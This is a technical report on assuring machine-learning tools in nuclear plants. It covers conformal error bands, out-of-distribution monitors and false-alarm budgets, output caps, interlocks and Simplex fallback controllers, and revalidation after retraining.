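Many models can give an error band with each prediction, but a band labelled 90 percent may not contain the true value 90 percent of the time, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Void Swelling Prediction* (2026) points out. Conformal prediction sets the width of the band from the model's errors on data kept out of its training.

Suppose a tool predicts the temperature of a pump bearing. The supplier runs the frozen model on 999 past records that it did not use for training, notes the size of each error and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. If the 900th is 1.5°C, the tool reports each new prediction as plus or minus 1.5°C. In general, with $n$ such calibration records and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, the margin $q$ is the error in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, and the true value $y$ and the prediction $\hat{y}$ satisfy

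$$P\left(|y-\hat{y}| \le q\right) \ge 1-\alpha$$

This guarantee holds for any model, although a poor model gets a wide band. It assumes that the calibration records and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probabilities. Lin and colleagues note that data recorded over time and out-of-distribution data both break this assumption. Plant readings are recorded over time, and a plant that has left the tool's domain produces out-of-distribution data, so the guarantee no longer holds in the situation the monitor is supposed to detect.

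Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over all cases. If a plant spends 95 percent of its time at steady power and the band contains the correct value 93 percent of the time there, it can do so only 33 percent of the time during power changes and still reach 90 percent overall. Nichols, Mascolino and Osborne (2026), in *Reliable Uncertainty Estimation for Machine-Learned Multigroup Cross Sections Without Retraining*, describe two remedies. Engineers can calibrate each group of cases separately, which gives a guarantee for each group but needs enough records in every group. They can also widen the band for inputs that a second network predicts to be difficult, though this only approximates a guarantee for each input.

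The coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) explains that a new set would give a different coverage. With only 99 records, a band meant to cover 90 percent of cases could easily cover 86 or 94 percent.

The same calculation can set an alarm threshold. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), a study of a space launcher, applies it to reconstruction errors. The threshold limits the share of familiar inputs that the monitor rejects, but engineers can't tell from it how many unfamiliar inputs the monitor will catch. For example, a monitor that rejected 1 percent of all inputs at random would meet a 1 percent limit on false alarms but would catch only about 1 percent of unfamiliar inputs.

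Adaptive conformal prediction drops the assumption of exchangeability. It widens the band after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success, so the miss rate approaches its target over time regardless of how the data change. With a target of 10 percent and a typical step size of 0.01, the formula that Lin and colleagues give guarantees a miss rate within one percentage point of the target after 9,100 predictions, or about six days at one a minute. Many of the misses could still fall within the same hour. The method also needs the true answer soon after each prediction. A thermometer provides this for bearing temperature, but engineers may not discover bearing wear until they open the pump.

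### How many alarms are true

A monitor that checks the pump tool's inputs once a minute makes 525,600 checks a year. If it wrongly rejects 0.1 percent of normal inputs, it gives about 526 false alarms a year. Suppose the plant really leaves the domain twice a year, and the monitor catches 90 percent of such departures, with one alarm for each. With $N$ checks, a false-alarm rate $f$, $d$ departures and a catch rate $c$, the share of alarms that are true is

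$$\frac{dc}{dc+Nf} = \frac{1.8}{1.8+525.6} \approx 0.0034$$

About 1 alarm in 290 is true. Catching every departure from the domain would barely change that ratio, because nearly all the alarms are false. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 3 in a million. Engineers who investigate 200 alarms and find nothing wrong will probably stop investigating them.

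A persistence rule raises an alarm only after several rejections in a row. The figures in the table are for one check a minute, with independent results. The last two columns compare a monitor that rejects 90 percent of inputs when the tool has left its domain with one that rejects 10 percent.

| Rejections needed in a row | False alarms a year | Average checks to an alarm, at 90% | Average checks to an alarm, at 10% |
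|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 526 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 110 |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 3.7 | 1,110 |

Requiring three rejections delays the stronger monitor's alarm by less than three minutes, but it raises the weaker monitor's average time to alarm from 10 minutes to more than 18 hours. Both monitors miss any departure that ends before the third check, which may not matter for bearing wear but could for a tool that controls a valve.

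The gain in the second column also depends heavily on false rejections being independent from one check to the next. A noisy sensor can cause false rejections for many minutes in a row. If each false rejection has an 80 percent chance of leading to another at the next check, the 526 rejections form about 105 runs. About 67 of those last at least three checks, so the rule leaves about 67 false alarms a year instead of almost none. There was a similar problem in the launcher study, where a whole run was judged by the number of rejected time windows, and a simple limit on that number could produce too many false alarms.

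The licensee can instead start by deciding how many false alarms staff have time to investigate. At one check a minute, a limit of one false alarm a week allows one false rejection in 10,080 checks. The engineers then raise the threshold until the monitor stays within that limit on normal plant data, and accept the resulting catch rate. Measuring such a low false alarm rate takes time, since ten weeks of data would contain only about ten false alarms.

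Checking less often also reduces false alarms. An hourly check with a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate gives about nine false alarms a year. If departures from the domain last long enough for the monitor to catch 90 percent of them, about one alarm in six is true. However, up to an hour can pass between a departure and the next check.

### A test on a simulator and a real plant

Blakely's study, published in October 2026, measured how well 11 detectors could catch imitation cyberattacks at a fixed false-alarm rate. Blakely took normal recordings from a real plant and a simulator and altered both in the same way to imitate attacks. The real plant was a test loop that circulates hot sodium, with 143 measured channels and no reactor. The simulator was the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant, with 53 channels. The detectors made one decision every 30 seconds with a false-alarm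 rate of 0.1 percent, or about three false alarms a day.

The table shows the percentage of altered moments that the best detector of each type flagged. The statistical detectors include one related to Mahalanobis distance, and the neural detectors are an autoencoder and a forecasting network. All results are for the second of four severity levels, at which the altered readings stay within each channel's permitted range.

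| Disturbance | Statistical, real plant | Statistical, simulator | Neural, real plant | Neural, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 100 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Unstable control loop | 100 | 100 | 1 | 90 |
| Loss of sensor precision | 100 | 100 | 0 | 79 |
| Linked readings shifted together | 100 | 100 | 2 | 41 |
| Small setpoint changes | 100 | 100 | 12 | 1 |
| Artificial flow oscillation | 6 | 100 | 1 | 34 |
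| Replay of old readings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Simulator results would have badly misled a licensee that used them to choose a neural detector. The statistical detectors did much better, but even they went from catching all of the flow oscillation to almost none. The detectors' ranking partly carried over, with a rank correlation of 0.65 at this budget, so a simulator can help a licensee choose between detectors, but it cannot supply the catch rate for a safety argument.

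No detector caught the replayed readings. They were genuine normal data from an earlier time, so nothing about their values was unfamiliar. A simple limit alarm gave no false alarms but also caught nothing at this severity.

The percentages are shares of altered moments, so a detector that flagged 10 percent of them might still have detected the disturbance eventually. Picking the best detector of each type after the test also favours the statistical group, which had four detectors while the other group had two. The two processes differ in other ways besides one being real and the other simulated, so the study can't show that simulation caused the gap. Nearly all the sodium loop's record was steady operation, with no start-ups or shutdowns, and Blakely expects learned detectors to do relatively better in changing conditions. The test periods also fell within the training data, so the study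 doesn't show how well any of the detectors would work on later readings.

A licensee could use the same method on its own plant records. Its engineers would add simulated stuck sensors, drifts and unusual combinations of readings to normal data, then measure how many the monitor detects within the alarm budget.

### How far to rely on these monitors

Adelard concludes that, for now, monitors "should not be heavily relied upon" to detect out-of-distribution inputs. A monitor trained on the tool's training data inherits the gaps and errors in that data. If the supplier's records include three weeks of readings from a stuck sensor, both the tool and its monitor may treat a flat signal as normal. Adelard adds that all such methods assume that the training data has the same distribution as the data in use, and that better detection can make the model's own predictions less accurate.

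Monitors of the model's internal state are even less independent, because they are part of the model or work from its outputs. They include the model's own confidence scores, which Adelard warns against treating as probabilities. A score of 0.95 does not mean the tool is wrong one time in 20.

These objections are much weaker against range and sensor checks, which engineers can write from knowledge of the plant and verify without the training data.

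The experiment in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* gives some support to both sides. It added three monitors to a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. The monitors checked the aircraft's position and angle, the general appearance of the image, and the network's internal values. The network was wrong on 20 percent of the ordinary test images. Together the monitors rejected about half of these errors, but they also rejected correct results on another 31 percent of all the images. The network was still wrong on 18 percent of the images they accepted, so the monitors did little better than rejecting images at random.

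Results on damaged images were more varied. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82 percent of images, and the image-appearance monitor rejected every one. Under a moderate frosted blur, the same monitor caught only about one error in six. A monitor may therefore help detect large departures from the network's domain even if it is nearly useless for catching ordinary mistakes.

A weak monitor can still be justified if a false rejection causes little disruption and the fallback is sound. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) observes that rejecting a known condition may add to staff workload, while accepting an unknown fault as a known condition could lead to wrong decisions. Suppose the pump tool's monitor catches only one of the two departures a year and still makes 526 false rejections. If each one replaces the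 tool's answer with "cannot judge" for a minute, the tool is unavailable for less than nine extra hours a year. Avoiding one misleading notice is worth that much downtime. If each false rejection instead sends a technician to take readings for an hour, the same monitor requires 526 hours of work for each departure it catches.

*A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates* (Vakhshouri, 2026) tests a case with a sound fallback. The surrogates quickly estimate plasma stability in fusion devices, and a slower physics code can do the same calculation. When the plasma shape changed, the surrogates' conformal error bands contained the true value less often than intended. Sending the cases flagged by the alarm to the physics code restored the intended coverage. A false rejection there uses some extra computing time. Few plant tools have a reference calculation like this, and in most cases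 the work goes back to a person.

Rejections will also tend to happen at the same time. A reactor trip or a large power change can take several tools out of their domains within minutes, when control-room operators are already busy. The licensee therefore has to plan for staff to take over from all of those tools at once, even if each monitor rarely rejects anything in normal operation. Adelard also wants the hazard analysis to cover what happens when a tool fails on an out-of-distribution input. For the pump tool, the analysts would assume that the monitor failed to detect that the tool had left its domain, then work out what harm a false notice or a missed bearing fault could do.

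## Limiting what the tool can do

If a monitor fails to detect that a tool is operating outside its domain, the tool keeps producing outputs, and the harm they can do depends on the surrounding equipment. A licensee could instruct a language model never to open a valve beyond 60 percent, or penalise an AI controller for doing so during training. Either measure makes the action less likely, whereas a mechanical stop on the valve prevents it regardless of the tool's output.

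### Caps, rate limits and interlocks

Engineers can cap an output at several points between the model and the plant. Adelard gives the example of a component that outputs a 16-bit integer, which can take only 65,536 values. Conventional software can also replace any value above a maximum with the maximum, or hardware can prevent a valve from opening far enough to exceed a certain flow. A physical stop is the hardest of these to defeat by accident because a software update cannot change it.

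A cap alone would still allow a valve to swing between closed and 60 percent every few seconds. Adelard warns that a learned controller may be so sensitive to noise that its output oscillates while the input is nearly constant. A rate limit of 5 percentage points a minute would reduce those swings to a fraction of a percentage point, and a full movement to 60 percent would take 12 minutes. The limit would also slow a correct response to a sudden disturbance, so it should apply only to the tool's commands, not to the protection system's.

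An interlock blocks an action unless a stated condition holds. Suppose two valves supply a heat exchanger and either can carry the full flow. Closing one is acceptable, but closing both stops the cooling. Separate limits on each valve cannot allow either one to close while preventing both from being closed at once. An interlock can, by blocking the closure of one valve unless the other is open.

Caps also don't limit effects that build up. A tank whose inlet valve is slightly too far open will eventually overflow, even if every command was within the cap. The licensee therefore needs a limit on the tank level as well as on the valve.

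### One-way links

A data diode is a link that can carry data in only one direction, typically because one end has a light source and the other has only a light detector. If the pump tool receives its readings through a diode, neither a faulty tool nor an intruder who takes it over can send a command back along that link. The receiving end can't signal the sender to resend lost data, so the tool has to detect gaps in its readings.

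A data diode suits tools that inform or advise. A tool that controls equipment needs a return path, so the limits have to be on that path. Even with an advisory tool, the diode doesn't stop an engineer from acting on the output. Bye asks what criteria would show that a system is confined and whether it has hidden links to the plant, and thinks there is probably no fixed answer.

### Checking an action before carrying it out

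Some outputs are hard to produce but easy to check. Adelard suggests testing a planned sequence of actions on a digital twin, a computer model of the real equipment that is continually updated with live measurements. If the predicted result breaks a limit, the system discards the plan.

In a presentation on a Purdue University project, Chatzidakis (2026) describes a semi-autonomous controller in which rules first restrict the available control actions. A neural network then forecasts the result of each remaining action, and a scoring system ranks them. The controller excludes any action forecast to exceed a safety constraint and takes the one with the highest score. This exclusion is meant to restrain the tool, but it relies on the tool's own learned model, which may forecast a safe result for an unsafe action in unfamiliar conditions.

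A physics model is less exposed to gaps in training data, but it has errors of its own. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports an average difference of 9.2 percent between predicted and measured power over full operating cycles at Purdue's research reactor. The paper attributes this mainly to possible errors in the curves that relate rod position to reactivity, and to errors that accumulate from one model to the next. With a model like that, an action predicted to peak at 100 percent power could easily reach 109 percent. The approval limit has to be lower than the real limit by more than the average error, because occasional large errors cause about as much trouble as typical ones.

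Adelard points out that a design tool can fail many times, as long as it produces one good design and the check on its output can identify it. But the check has to be more reliable when the tool fails more often. Suppose a tool proposes arrangements of fuel for the next cycle, and an established physics code checks them. If only 1 proposal in 100 is acceptable and the check wrongly passes 1 in 1,000 of the bad ones, every 100 proposals yield one good arrangement and, on average, 0.1 bad ones that passed. About 1 in 11 approved arrangements would then be bad, which is far too many, even though the check rejects 99.9 percent of bad proposals.

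### Handing over to a simpler controller

In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the process until a decision module switches control to a simple one. The simple controller may perform worse, but it only has to keep the plant safe, so engineers can make it small enough to verify.

Suppose a tank overflows at 8 metres. With the inlet valve fully open and the outlet blocked, the level rises by 0.2 metres a minute. The simple controller does nothing except close the valve, which takes three minutes from fully open. The flow falls steadily during those three minutes, so the level rises by another 0.3 metres. From half open, closing takes half as long and starts from half the flow, which adds only 0.075 metres. If $h$ is the level in metres and $v$ is the valve opening from 0 to 1, the simple controller can still prevent an overflow whenever

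$$h + 0.3v^2 \le 8$$

The states that satisfy this condition form the recoverable region. With the valve fully open, the region ends at 7.7 metres. The decision module then follows these steps every 30 seconds:

1. Read the level and the valve position.
2. Take the valve position that the learned controller proposes.
3. Calculate the worst state the tank could reach before the next check, assuming a blocked outlet and the largest possible sensor errors.
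4. If that state is in the recoverable region, send the learned controller's command to the valve.
5. If it isn't, discard the command and let the simple controller close the valve.
6. Return control to the learned controller only after the level has stayed well inside the region for a set time, or after an engineer has found the cause.

Leaving sensor errors aside, a fully open valve can add 0.1 metres in 30 seconds, so the module switches when the level passes 7.6 metres. At 7.8 metres, it would still let the learned controller hold the valve half open. Step 6 stops control from passing back and forth between the two controllers every 30 seconds.

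The module accepts a command only after establishing that the tank will still be recoverable at the next check, so the switch never comes too late, provided that the tank started inside the region. This argument depends on the sensors, the decision module, the simple controller and the figure for the fastest possible rise, but not on how the learned controller works or how often it is wrong. If the level could rise by 0.3 metres a minute, a switch at 7.6 metres would be too late, because the level would be heading for 8.2 metres. The safety claim now rests on conventional equipment, which has to meet the standard required for the hazard.

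Simplex can work even where no simple program could do the AI's job, because closing a valve is much easier than controlling the level well. Where a person is the only fallback, the margin has to be much larger. If a control-room operator needs ten minutes to take over and the valve stays fully open meanwhile, the level rises by 2 metres, so the handover has to begin at 5.6 metres instead of 7.6. The licensee would do better to have the equipment close the valve first and then call the operator.

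However, closing the valve is not always safe. A steam generator that receives no water boils dry, so its simple controller has to keep the water level between two limits, and the recoverable region has a lower edge too. A pump failure may leave no recoverable states, in which case the learned controller should not be running. The decision module also needs its own level sensor, because a faulty reading from a shared sensor would affect both the module and the learned controller.

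For some processes, engineers can't calculate a recoverable region. Lin and colleagues offer another trigger for these cases. Their monitor forecasts the system's state over a short period and finds the smallest margin to a stated safety limit in that time. It raises an alarm if the margin, allowing for forecast error, falls below zero, so it need not react to unfamiliar inputs that the controller is handling well. They tested it on predicting car collisions. Its error guarantee is only a long-run average, so a plant should treat it as an early warning and keep a fixed physical limit as a backup.

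### Three claims and what each must prove

Adelard identifies three claims that a licensee can make about a hazard from an AI component. A single safety case will usually make different claims for different hazards.

| Claim | What the licensee has to prove | How the proof can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's failure is harmless | The plant stays safe for every output the tool can produce, in every combination | The output reaches a safety function by a route nobody considered, such as advice to staff |
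| Other equipment or people prevent the harm | They detect each hazardous output in time, and the recovery works | The monitor shares a sensor with the tool, or the person has too little time |
| The tool removes more risk than it adds | The size of both risks, and that no reasonably practicable alternative does better | The benefit exists only in some conditions, or false alarms use it up |

The claim that a failure of the tool would be harmless is the simplest to support, because the licensee can prove it without understanding the model. But the same proof would work for Adelard's random-number generator, so the licensee needs separate evidence that the tool is useful.

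That evidence can come from fairly few tests. Suppose engineers run the learned controller and the existing one through the same 100 simulated disturbances, and the learned controller gives smaller temperature swings in 60 of them. If the two were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur about 3 percent of the time. A hundred runs can therefore give reasonable evidence that the learned controller is useful, whereas showing a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 failure-free tests. The engineers would still have to check how much worse the learned controller was in the other 40 runs.

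To claim that other equipment prevents the harm, analysts must know what could go wrong. For a learned controller that operates one valve, they can list the dangerous outputs: too far open, too far closed, or changing too fast. They can't be confident that any such list is complete for an agent that plans sequences of actions across several systems.

The trade-off claim needs the most numbers. For example, if a worker would receive 0.2 millisieverts per inspection of a radioactive area, and retrieving a stuck robot gives someone 5 millisieverts, replacing the worker with a robot reduces the total dose only if the robot gets stuck on fewer than 1 inspection in 25. Adelard considers a successful justification infeasible where failures, or recovery from them, are far more hazardous than the original task.

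### What backup protection leaves unsolved

Even with an independent protection system behind it, an erratic controller adds to the risk by raising the number of demands. If $d$ is the number of demands a year and $p$ is the protection system's probability of failure on demand, the yearly frequency of unprotected events, in which the plant needs protection and doesn't get it, is

$$f = d \times p$$

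Suppose a protection system fails once in 100,000 demands, a reliability that would require more than one computer-based system under ONR's limit. With the existing controller, the plant needs protection 0.5 times a year, so it would average 5 unprotected events per million years. If a learned controller raises the demands to 2 a year, the average rises to 20 and the risk from these events quadruples, even though the protection system is as reliable as before.

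A Simplex arrangement can recover much of the loss. If the simple controller takes over in time to prevent 90% of the 1.5 extra demands, 0.15 remain, and the total is 6.5 unprotected events per million years. That is still more than with the old controller, so the licensee would need to show a benefit elsewhere.

A licensee can at least measure the demand rate. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below two a year, a plant has to run for 18 months without a demand, or for about two years and four months with only one. Simulation can provide earlier evidence.

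The multiplication assumes that $p$ is the same whatever caused the demand. If the controller and the protection system share a sensor, a fault in that sensor might both cause a demand and prevent the trip. If this happened in only 1 demand in 1,000, two demands a year would give about 2,000 unprotected events per million years, a hundred times the number calculated above. Independence between the two systems can therefore matter more than the quality of either.

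A tool that can trip the reactor may also trip it unnecessarily. Adelard notes that an increase in these spurious trips may cancel the benefit of detecting faults earlier. After every trip, needed or not, the cooling equipment has to remove the decay heat.

### The 2026 test at Purdue

In July 2026, Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) announced a test of automatic power control on a working reactor. The laboratory ran the test with Purdue University and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Computers in Idaho calculated movements for an auxiliary rod in Purdue's PUR-1 reactor in Indiana, and the connection included a cloud service in Virginia. The team first used an ordinary digital control loop, then added a reinforcement learning model, which learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward.

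The reactor's low power limits what could go wrong. Its licence allows at most 10 kilowatts of heat, according to *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025). Purdue University's *At the nation’s only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026) compares the reactor's output to the power used by about ten microwave ovens. Its decay heat just after shutdown would be 600 or 700 watts, compared with 200 megawatts for a large power reactor.

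Theos and colleagues describe how the Purdue set-up separates the experiment from the licensed controls. Readings leave the reactor's control system through a data diode. The digital twin sends commands only to a separate test rig in the reactor pool. The rig has its own controller and moves the auxiliary rod, a sealed plastic container of indium foils that changes the reactivity only slightly. The licensed control system still operates the three normal control rods. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the reactor's own safety controls could override the digital twin throughout the test.

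The separation is electronic, not physical. The reactor's neutron detectors register the effect of moving the auxiliary rod, and a control-room operator had to make compensating movements to keep the power steady while the researchers measured that effect. The rod's small effect on reactivity limits how fast the power can rise, but not how far. With the neutron data that Theos and colleagues give for PUR-1, and ignoring any feedback from temperature, an illustrative reactivity of 0.001 above the balance point would double the power about every 38 seconds. Starting at 1 kilowatt, the reactor would pass its licensed limit in a little over two minutes. The rod's small effect therefore could not replace the reactor's own protection.

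The team reported that it had reduced small power fluctuations and kept the reactor steady without anyone moving a control rod by hand on site. The announcement contains no figures for the size of the fluctuations, the length of the test or the difference between the learned model and the ordinary loop. The 9.2 percent prediction error comes from a different run, in which the digital twin supported people moving the rods. In that run, the twin's calculations and displays kept within the reactor's one-second cycle. When the researchers allowed for the 390 milliseconds that encrypted communication takes, the three-dimensional neutron display was sometimes late.

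The test is good evidence that a learned model can send usable commands to a real reactor over a long-distance network, but it says little about whether the limits around the model work, because the team did not report trying to challenge them. A direct test would replace the model with a random command generator and record how far reactor power moved before something stopped it.

Lee and colleagues trace neural-network control of reactors to at least the 1990s, but published work on learned control under explicit limits is still mostly done in simulation, as are the tests in *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*. At PUR-1, Theos and colleagues have a predictive controller for the auxiliary rod with limits on reactor power, reactivity and the rate of power change. It sets the rod's movements by optimising over a forecast, so it is related to learned control but is not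 an example of it.

*GURU* (2026) describes a similar controller for a simulated 100-kilowatt reactor. One of its settings maximises power while keeping the fuel below a temperature cap. An optimiser with that objective will hold the fuel at the cap for as long as possible. If its model underestimates the fuel temperature by 20°C, the fuel will spend most of its time 20°C above the cap. A controller that follows a schedule might rarely come near the cap.

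### What tighter limits cost

Tighter limits are easier to prove but leave the AI less to improve, and this trade-off can be steep. Suppose, for example, that a learned controller adds a correction to a conventional controller's valve command, and the ideal corrections follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

| Cap on the correction | Share of the time the ideal correction exceeds the cap |
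|---|---|
| ±2 points | 69% |
| ±5 points | 32% |
| ±10 points | 5% |

A cap of 2 points would hold the learned controller at its limit most of the time. Widening the cap from 5 to 10 points allows the full correction in another 27 percent of cases, but doubles the range analysts have to prove safe. If the tool corrects four valves at once, doubling the range for each valve multiplies the space of possible combinations by 16. The largest corrections are also likely to come during unusual disturbances, where a better response would help most but developers have the least data.

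A cap can be so tight that the AI system is no longer worth installing. Adelard considers an AI system unlikely to be justifiable if it has marginal benefits in only some conditions, particularly if it introduces significant new hazards. If a controller limited to 2 points barely reduces the temperature swings, the licensee would do better to keep its existing controller than to buy a new system that it must maintain and whose failures it must analyse.

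## Keeping a tool inside its limits after installation

Licensees set a tool's limits based on what they know at installation. Afterwards, the plant ages, the supplier improves the tool, and staff find new uses for it. Any of these can make the limits wrong without anyone deciding to change them.

### How a plant drifts away from its tools

Suppose the pump tool reports possible wear when a sensor reads 4 millimetres per second of vibration, and the sensor loses 0.5 percent of its original sensitivity every month. After 18 months the sensor reads 9 percent low, so a bearing has to vibrate at 4.4 millimetres per second before the tool reports possible wear. No single reading looks wrong during this gradual change, which engineers call drift. Technicians can catch it by taking a handheld reading at each pump every few months and comparing it with the installed sensor's reading.

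Trends in the tool's results can also warn of a problem. If notices fall from eight in the first year to two in the second, the pumps may be healthier or the sensors less sensitive, and the handheld readings would show which. Staff may not think to check them, because people can go on trusting a tool for its past performance after it has become less reliable, as Adelard notes.

New fuel mainly affects tools that use measurements from the core. The commercial tool ThermalLimits.ai, for example, forecasts how close the fuel in a boiling water reactor will come to its thermal limits. Blue Wave AI Labs worked on it with two US nuclear companies, according to Nuclear News' *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award* (2025). Suppose a plant with such a tool adopts a new fuel design and replaces a third of its fuel at each refuelling. The new design then makes up one-third of the core in the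 first cycle, two-thirds in the second and all of it in the third. None of these cores appears in the plant's earlier records, so staff have to check the forecasts against measurements after each of the three refuellings.

A single maintenance job can invalidate a tool. For example, a crew might move a vibration sensor to a stiffer part of the pump casing, where its readings could change, without knowing that a model uses them. The licensee can list the tool's sensors and equipment in its work-order system so that a job on any of them prompts a review of the tool.

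### Why retraining cancels old tests

Retraining a model on recent data can correct drift, but it also changes the model's behaviour on all inputs, including those it handled well. Adelard expects such changes to introduce new errors, so the earlier test results no longer apply.

For example, the old version of the pump tool might be right on 960 of 1,000 test records, and a retrained version on 970. The new version may have corrected 25 mistakes and made 15 new ones. If 12 of the new mistakes are at 45 to 60 percent power, where the old version made none, the tool is worse in that range. Engineers will find this only if they compare the two versions record by record.

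Retrained models also need fresh test records. If a supplier retrains the model ten times and keeps the version that scores best on the same 1,000 records, the choice depends partly on luck. If all ten versions are really 96 percent accurate and make independent errors, the highest score will average about 97 percent.

A successful tool can make its own retraining harder. If staff replace bearings at the first sign of wear, recent records contain hardly any severely worn ones. A model retrained only on those records may no longer recognise severe wear, so the supplier has to keep the old examples.

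### Models that keep learning

A model that learns during use could adjust to ageing sensors by itself, but the licensee would have to show that every change it might make to itself is safe. Adelard considers this infeasible in most cases. A model that updates once a minute, for example, goes through 525,600 versions a year.

Such a model can also learn to treat a fault as normal. Suppose a tool compares each week's vibration with a baseline, on a scale where a healthy bearing scores 100, and reports wear when the gap reaches 20 points. Wear adds $s$ points a week, and the tool moves its baseline towards the latest reading by a fraction $\lambda$ of the gap. The gap $g$ then changes from week to week according to

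$$g_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,g_t + s$$

and settles at $s/\lambda$. If wear adds 1 point a week and the baseline closes a tenth of the gap, the gap never exceeds 10 points. The tool never reports the bearing as long as wear continues at that rate, whereas a fixed baseline would have produced a notice after 20 weeks. The learning tool would respond only if wear accelerated to more than 2 points a week, which might be shortly before the bearing failed.

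A model that keeps learning during operation might still be acceptable where independent equipment provides all the protection, as Winther and Fredriksen argue. But the evidence that the model is useful goes out of date as the model changes. For most plant tools, periodic offline retraining on new data gives much of the same benefit.

### Deciding how much to test again

Adelard would normally expect complete revalidation after any change to the training data, algorithm or training process. For changes elsewhere in the plant, the licensee has to show that the existing training and test data still suit the new conditions. The licensee can sort likely changes in advance, perhaps as follows.

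| Change | What to repeat | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier retrains the pump tool with a few extra records | All tests | Any answer may have changed |
| Technicians fit a new type of vibration sensor | Tests of the existing model with the new sensor, in every permitted condition | The model is the same but its inputs differ |
| Engineers change the score at which the tool issues a notice | The count of missed and false notices, recalculated from stored scores | The model's scores stay the same |
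| IT staff move the tool to a new computer | A replay of stored inputs | Identical outputs show that the move had no effect on them |
| Staff add documents to an assistant's library | A fixed set of test questions | The assistant may now retrieve different passages |
| The plant adopts a new fuel design | Nothing for the pump tool | It uses no measurements from the core |
| Control-room operators start using a maintenance tool | Hazard analysis and trials with the new users | The software is the same but an error may have worse consequences |

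If the model fails partial revalidation with the new sensor and the supplier retrains it, every test must be repeated, which could take months for a tool that needs tens of thousands of simulations. Adelard advises considering this burden during development, since it may be manageable only for systems that will change very rarely.

### Introducing a tool in stages

Introducing a tool in stages exposes many problems before a wrong answer can do much harm. The table shows possible stages for a tool that adjusts a feedwater valve.

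| Stage | What the tool does | When to move forward | When to move back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Calculates valve positions and stores them out of the crew's sight | After 12 months that cover every permitted condition, with no dangerous proposal left unexplained | End the trial if the tool's connection disturbs other equipment |
| Advice only | Shows proposals to the crew, who move the valve themselves | When crews reliably reject bad proposals and accept good ones | After the crew accepts a dangerous proposal or fails a periodic test |
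| Limited action | Moves the valve by up to 5 percentage points; the crew can override it | Only with a new safety argument | After any dangerous movement or failed handover to the old controller |

Silent running records what the tool would have proposed while the existing controller runs the plant, so it can't show how the plant would respond to a long series of the tool's own actions. A small error that the existing controller kept correcting might build up once the tool takes over, so engineers need simulator runs with the tool in control before they allow it to act. Silent running also provides no evidence about how crews respond to advice.

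A year of silent running is weak evidence of how well a tool detects rare faults. If two bearings wear out during the year and the pump tool finds both, a tool that finds only half of all worn bearings would also find both one time in four. False notices are easier to assess. Three months without one is enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the tool averages fewer than one false notice a month.

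Returning a tool to an earlier stage should require much less evidence than advancing it. One dangerous action is reason enough to return the valve to the old controller while engineers look for the cause. A retrained model should also go back to silent running, because the good record belongs to the previous version.

### Periodic tests, responsibility and contracts

Engineers can replay stored inputs through a frozen model every month and compare the outputs with the originals. If the model should always give the same output for the same input, any difference means that someone has changed the model, its settings or the software around it. This test can't reveal drift, because the stored inputs stay the same. To detect drift, engineers need recent records with independently established answers, such as readings from pumps that technicians have since opened.

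Language models are harder to test because they may word an answer differently each time, and someone has to judge whether it is right. The American Nuclear Society's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* reports that nuclear AI products lack standard benchmarks. Atomic Canyon, a California supplier, and Idaho National Laboratory plan to release a set for document assistants. Meanwhile, a licensee can keep its own test set of a few hundred questions, with answers that its engineers have checked.

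Logs should record the model version, the input, the output, who received the output and what they did next. If engineers later discover a fault in one version, they can trace the decisions that relied on it. Nordic licensees have security teams or councils that decide whether to allow new technology, according to Energiforsk. After approval, one named person at the plant should have the authority to withdraw the tool immediately.

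Staff need training when the tool is installed and again when its operating limits change. Nuclear Engineering International lists training among the gaps in US guidance because it is unclear how programmes should change if AI alters the role of control-room operators.

A contract that forbids silent updates would require the supplier to deliver numbered versions, disclose every change and let the licensee decide when to install each one. It should also guarantee access to the old version in case the new one fails its tests. Security patches complicate this, since leaving a known weakness unpatched may be more dangerous than updating hastily. If the supplier keeps the model's files separate from the operating system, staff can patch the operating system quickly and then replay stored inputs to check the model's outputs.

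The licensee also has to read the licence terms of any model the tool is built on. The licence for Meta's language model Llama 2 prohibits use in nuclear industries, though Energiforsk describes such clauses as rare.

### Document assistants in the US fleet

US plants are now making these choices on a large scale. During 2026, suppliers offered AI to nearly all of the country's 94 reactors and most accepted, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). One product, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), became available across the fleet in August 2026 after a six-month pilot. Atomic Canyon developed it with the Nuclear Energy Institute, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

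World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes the two functions NIVA started with. One uses NRC guidance and industry reports to answer plain-language questions. The other finds records of past events and lets users ask about them.

*Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), presented to an NRC symposium on behalf of EPRI, lists those two uses and a third, troubleshooting, but no prohibited uses. It includes "decision support" among the project's aims. *Nuclear Industry Use of AI* (Slider and Voelsing, 2025), presented at an NRC workshop, comes closest to a general restriction by stating that people validate AI output and make the decisions. It also states that many current uses, such as finding information, are outside NRC requirements. For those uses, the licensee's own rules matter most.

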